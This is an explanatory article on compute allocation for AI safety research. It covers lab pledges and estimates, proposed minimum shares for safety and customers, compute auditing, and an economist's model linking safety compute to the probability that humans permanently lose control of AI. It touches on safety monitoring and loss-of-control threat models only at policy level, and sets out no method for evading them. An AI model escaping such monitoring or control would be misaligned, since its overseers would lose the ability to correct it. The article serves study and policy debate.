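The words "so far" made the pledge much smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled every year, as it has recently, a fifth of its July 2023 fleet would be only 0.3 percent of its fleet three years later. (OpenAI may also have been counting chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share larger.)

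OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs and never came close to providing the promised fifth. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing how much compute the team received.

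Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute.

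Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that one week. Anthropic doesn't normally track compute this way, and the registration statement for its share offering describes its compute as a single pool, assessed "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one large training run could change the share by several percentage points. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, which should make later estimates more reliable.

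According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's total effort on safety. This is fair, since a team that looks for signs of deception in a finished model may need skilled people and only a little inference. But some safety experiments involve training many models, and a low share could also mean that researchers have learned not to ask for that much compute.

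These percentages are shares of different totals. Research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, so 6 percent of research compute is about 4 percent of all its compute. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but budgets include salaries as well as chips.

A company's safety spending may also include running costs. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This is unrelated to the 20 percent pledged in 2023. Monitoring can stop today's models from doing damage, but it isn't research into making later ones safer. A company that reported monitoring and research together as "safety" could seem to be doing far more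 research than it was.

No American rule requires a minimum amount of compute for safety research. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord committing them to monitor their models and accept independent audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research either.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

An August 2026 proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would have the US government set minimum shares. The AI Futures Project is a group of forecasters who think that AI may soon automate AI research and that humans could then lose control of it. They suggest that each leading company should have to spend, for example:

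- at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers
- at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes, or on donations of compute to outside safety non-profits.

That would leave 5 percent for capability research. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether to impose them sooner. They would start by requiring at least about 5 percent of compute to go to safety, a share small enough that companies would do little harm if they spent it all on capabilities, and raise the minimum as the rules improved.

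The safety minimum requires companies to publish their safety research because auditors would struggle to tell it from capability research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and the company knows far more about its experiments than a regulator does. Under this rule, auditors mostly have to check that the company has released its code and results.

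Suppose a company spends $10 million of compute on a discovery that would earn it $30 million if it stayed secret. If it has to publish the discovery, it still spends the $10 million, but its competitors can use the result too, so it has much less reason to pass off capability research as safety research.

The AI Futures Project admits several weaknesses:

- Companies may keep their best code out of published experiments, so the safety research may be less relevant to their newest models. The proposal would allow them to withhold code that reveals a model's design, and would let auditors approve other exceptions.
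- A company could use its customers to improve its models, for instance by paying one to generate training data. The group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data.
- A constant share slows progress most at lower levels of capability, while the group thinks delay is most valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and can also help with safety research.
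- Some safety research would still improve capabilities. The group's projection assumes that it helps as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research.

Publishing discoveries also shares them with Chinese companies. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so it thinks the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead. The one-year figure is a guess, and publishing more would presumably shorten the gap.

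Other researchers have tried to define capability research directly. Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capability research, because wrongly exempting work that speeds up AI is worse than wrongly restricting work that doesn't (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*). They would even drop the exemption for some safety work if auditors found it too hard to apply. This would make cheating harder but leave companies less compute for safety research, so publication seems better when the aim is to increase safety research.

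Either approach needs reliable records of how companies use compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours behind every piece of work, along with details such as the type of work, the user and the model. Companies would then convert GPU-hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the work into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. In one of the paper's examples, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and customers get 51 percent.

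Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method isn't secure enough to verify a slowdown. They think auditors could use further measures to keep the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, auditors could check a cut from 66 to 20 percent. But a company could still hide more than the 5 percent that the AI Futures Project would leave for capability research.

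### Waiting for a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes moving compute only if automated AI research proves dangerous enough. The government would first specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute from those activities to customers and new applications, or to safety research and society's defences. The institute doesn't suggest percentages, but it wants CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to develop guidelines in advance, including on how to divide resources between capability and safety research.

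If automated research turns out to be less dangerous than feared, this approach does little harm. The minimum shares could do a lot of harm, since they would slow research that might lead to new medicines or other useful technology. The institute also stresses that research under limits could still advance faster than it does today.

The disadvantage is that officials would have to recognise the danger in time. The institute itself describes a scenario in which automated research produces a jump in ability as large as Claude Mythos's every week or even every day. A risk assessment that took a month would then be useless. Minimum shares can take effect at a milestone that is easier to recognise, and companies can practise meeting them beforehand.

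The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot that sets a minimum of 5 to 20 percent of compute for safety research. A 5 percent minimum would hardly burden Anthropic, which probably already spends about 4 percent of its compute on safety, though it might have to publish more of that work. Governments could combine the two approaches by starting with this pilot and applying the 70 percent customer minimum only when a company crosses a risk threshold.

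### A model of the trade-off

Extra compute for safety has to come from somewhere. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out whether customers or capability research should give it up. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If nobody intervenes, this takes 18 months. The company divides its compute among three uses:

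research share + safety share + customer share = 100%

The baseline shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Total compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share grows in absolute terms.

The speed of capability research depends on its compute and on how good the current models are at research:

research speed = model's research ability × (research share × total compute)^ε

The exponent ε is an elasticity that sets how strongly speed responds to compute. Gan uses one-half, so halving the research share reduces speed to √½, or 71 percent, of what it would otherwise be at any given level of ability. The period then lasts 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in total compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

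The same equation roughly estimates the effect of the AI Futures Project's minimums. If capability research went from 50 percent of compute to the equivalent of 10 percent, including the help it gets from safety research, its speed would fall to 45 percent and the period would last about 28 months.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of what the company learns at the baseline needs no extra compute, because staff learn it from things like studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns:

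speed of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Danger comes from two sources. One grows with the time that people spend using a dangerous model, and the other with each advance in capability, however long it takes. Slower research therefore increases the first kind of danger but gives safety researchers more time to reduce both. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period, calls the total H, and converts it to a probability:

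probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Catastrophe here means that humans permanently lose control of AI.

A regulator then tries to make H as small as possible within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the baseline 18 months. (Gan calls the second limit the service budget.) The value of customers' compute rises with its square root, so an 11.5 percent loss allows their share to fall from 45 percent to

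45% × (1 − 0.115)² ≈ 35.2%

The other 9.8 percentage points go to safety. Capability research keeps its 50 percent in each of these cases:

| Plan | Safety share | Customer share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change during the period | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

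Customers lose the same total amount under each of the last three plans, so the plans' different results come entirely from timing. Knowledge gained early reduces nearly all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less when a given share of compute is taken early, because the models are less capable and total compute is smaller. A regulator doesn't need all 12 stages, since changing the shares once achieves most of the benefit.

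### Who should pay

Taking compute from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than taking the same amount from customers, because it gives safety researchers extra time. But it also delays better models and the end of capability research, when its chips become available for other uses.

Whether safety research should get its compute from customers or from capability research depends on how many of those chips can then serve customers. If all of them can, customers would have 95 percent of the compute afterwards, and they would lose a lot of service from the delay. Taking compute from customers would then reduce danger by 0.084 units per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research, so customers should give up the compute. If none of the chips can serve customers, the figure for capability research is 0.111, and capability research should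 give up some compute too. The better choice changes at the point where customers would end up with 63.5 percent of the compute.

Other assumptions can also change who should give up compute. With the 11.5 percent limit, research should give it up if research starts with more than 64 percent of compute or if ε is below 0.31, no matter how many chips can serve customers. Customers should give it up if research starts with less than 42 percent or if ε is above 0.85, even if they can't use the freed chips. If a regulator allowed customers to lose more than about 30 percent of the value of their services, research should give up some too in the baseline, because each further cut hurts customers more.

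Anthropic's accounts suggest that research should be worthwhile there. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to other uses. But that share includes free users and the company's internal use of its models, so capability research alone might still be below 64 percent. OpenAI spent about half its compute on research and development in 2025, which is between the two limits.

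Evidence on prices also favours taking compute from research rather than from customers. Gan cites a study finding that when the price of using AI models falls by 1 percent, customers buy just over 1 percent more. In the model, this implies that customers lose value quickly as their share of compute shrinks. Customers may respond more strongly to price changes over several years, which would weaken this argument.

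The best-known result, the fall from 75 to 51 percent, comes from a plan that moves compute from customers to safety research, even though the limited evidence about Anthropic suggests that the compute should come from capability research. The model supports giving safety research more compute in either case.

### What the result assumes

The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also borrows the project's estimate that careful regulation could reduce the probability to 40 percent, and assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect. That assumption determines how productive safety research is in the model. Nobody has measured that productivity, so the fall to 51 percent follows from those judgments and is not a forecast.

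The 12-stage plan reduces the danger, H, by about half whatever the starting probability of catastrophe. It would lower a 25 percent chance of catastrophe without intervention to 14 percent, and a 5 percent chance to 2.6 percent.

The productivity of safety research matters more. If the pause would reduce the probability only to 50 percent, the probability under the 12-stage plan is 58 percent instead of 51. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline and the underlying dangers are the same, the probability is 98 percent without extra safety compute and about 97 percent with a constant increase. The model also assumes that danger ends when AI reaches its final level. If the danger continued at its final rate after that and declined only as safety knowledge grew, the probability would be over 99 percent with or without the increase.

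The argument for acting early could also fail. The AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to help with safety research, which is a reason to save compute for later. This would reverse Gan's timing only if safety research became more than three times as productive during the period, which seems possible if AI can do most of the research by then. Using compute early is also less attractive if safety progress depends on the absolute amount of compute, as Gan assumes for capability research, rather than on safety's share of it.

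Gan finds that uncertainty about the productivity of safety research doesn't much change which constant shares are best. Whether safety research also speeds up capabilities matters more. If it does, a plan causes less delay, so the regulator can allocate more compute to safety. This supports the AI Futures Project's suggestion that auditors examine research results as well as count GPU-hours.

The model includes competition between companies only through the 12-month limit, which stands in for a rival that could overtake the company. It leaves out who bears the financial cost. A company that loses customers might raise less money and buy fewer chips, which would affect all three uses.

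### What a customer minimum does for access

Requiring companies to devote 70 percent of their compute to outside customers would make existing models more widely available. If paying customers now get 27 percent of a company's compute, the rule would give them about 2.6 times as much. The company would probably have to lower prices or relax usage limits to find enough buyers. Westover and Sheffield note that outside access also spreads information about what models can do, as well as power, so a company would be less able to keep its best AI to itself.

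A minimum share of compute for customers doesn't guarantee fair access, because a company could sell all of that share to banks and large software firms. Governments could require part of the 70 percent to go to free users, schools and public-interest organisations. Scientists who need to train or alter a model would still depend on public compute, and wider use would also help some attackers.

Gan's customer-funded plans would reduce access at first. In the plan with one change, customers start with 24 percent of compute instead of 45. A company would probably ration the smaller supply by price, which would hurt students and small charities before it hurt large businesses. The model measures only the total value of the service, not who receives it. A regulator who chose such a plan could protect a small amount of free use while reducing safety only slightly.

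### Compute for outside researchers

Companies have an interest in finding their own models safe, so some safety compute should go to people who don't work for them. The amounts on offer have been small. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, announced $10 million in grants for alignment research. Graduate students could receive $150,000 for a year, half of it for compute and other research costs. At $2 per GPU-hour, $75,000 would buy 37,500 hours, enough to run four H100s for just over a year.

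In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme with grants of up to £1 million and as much as £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Those credits would buy about 3 million GPU-hours. If Anthropic used 60 percent of its end-of-2025 fleet for research and 6 percent of that for safety, its safety researchers would use the same amount in about three days.

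General public computing programmes also support safety research. Isambard-AI supported experiments that trained models on stories about dangerous AI. NAIRR accepts safety projects, but the number of projects doesn't show how many GPU-hours they receive.

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and the power to fund priority work at AI companies, including compute for their alignment teams. That money would also have to pay for a much larger staff, but even if CAISI spent all of it on compute at $2 per GPU-hour, it would get 42 million GPU-hours, less than Isambard-AI can supply in a year. A subsidy would also help outside researchers more than it would help a company that already has a million chips and can choose to give its safety team more of them.

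The companies could donate much more. If the five leading developers met a 25 percent safety minimum, they would set aside about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, based on their fleets at the end of 2025. Donating 1 percent of that would give outsiders about 15,000 chips, nearly three times as many as Isambard-AI has.

A company that chose who received its donated computing hours could exclude its critics. It would be better for companies to give the hours to a public programme such as NAIRR, which could choose projects through peer review without giving donors a vote. Researchers could study a closed model's internals without a copy of the model if companies ran approved experiments on their own machines and returned the results.
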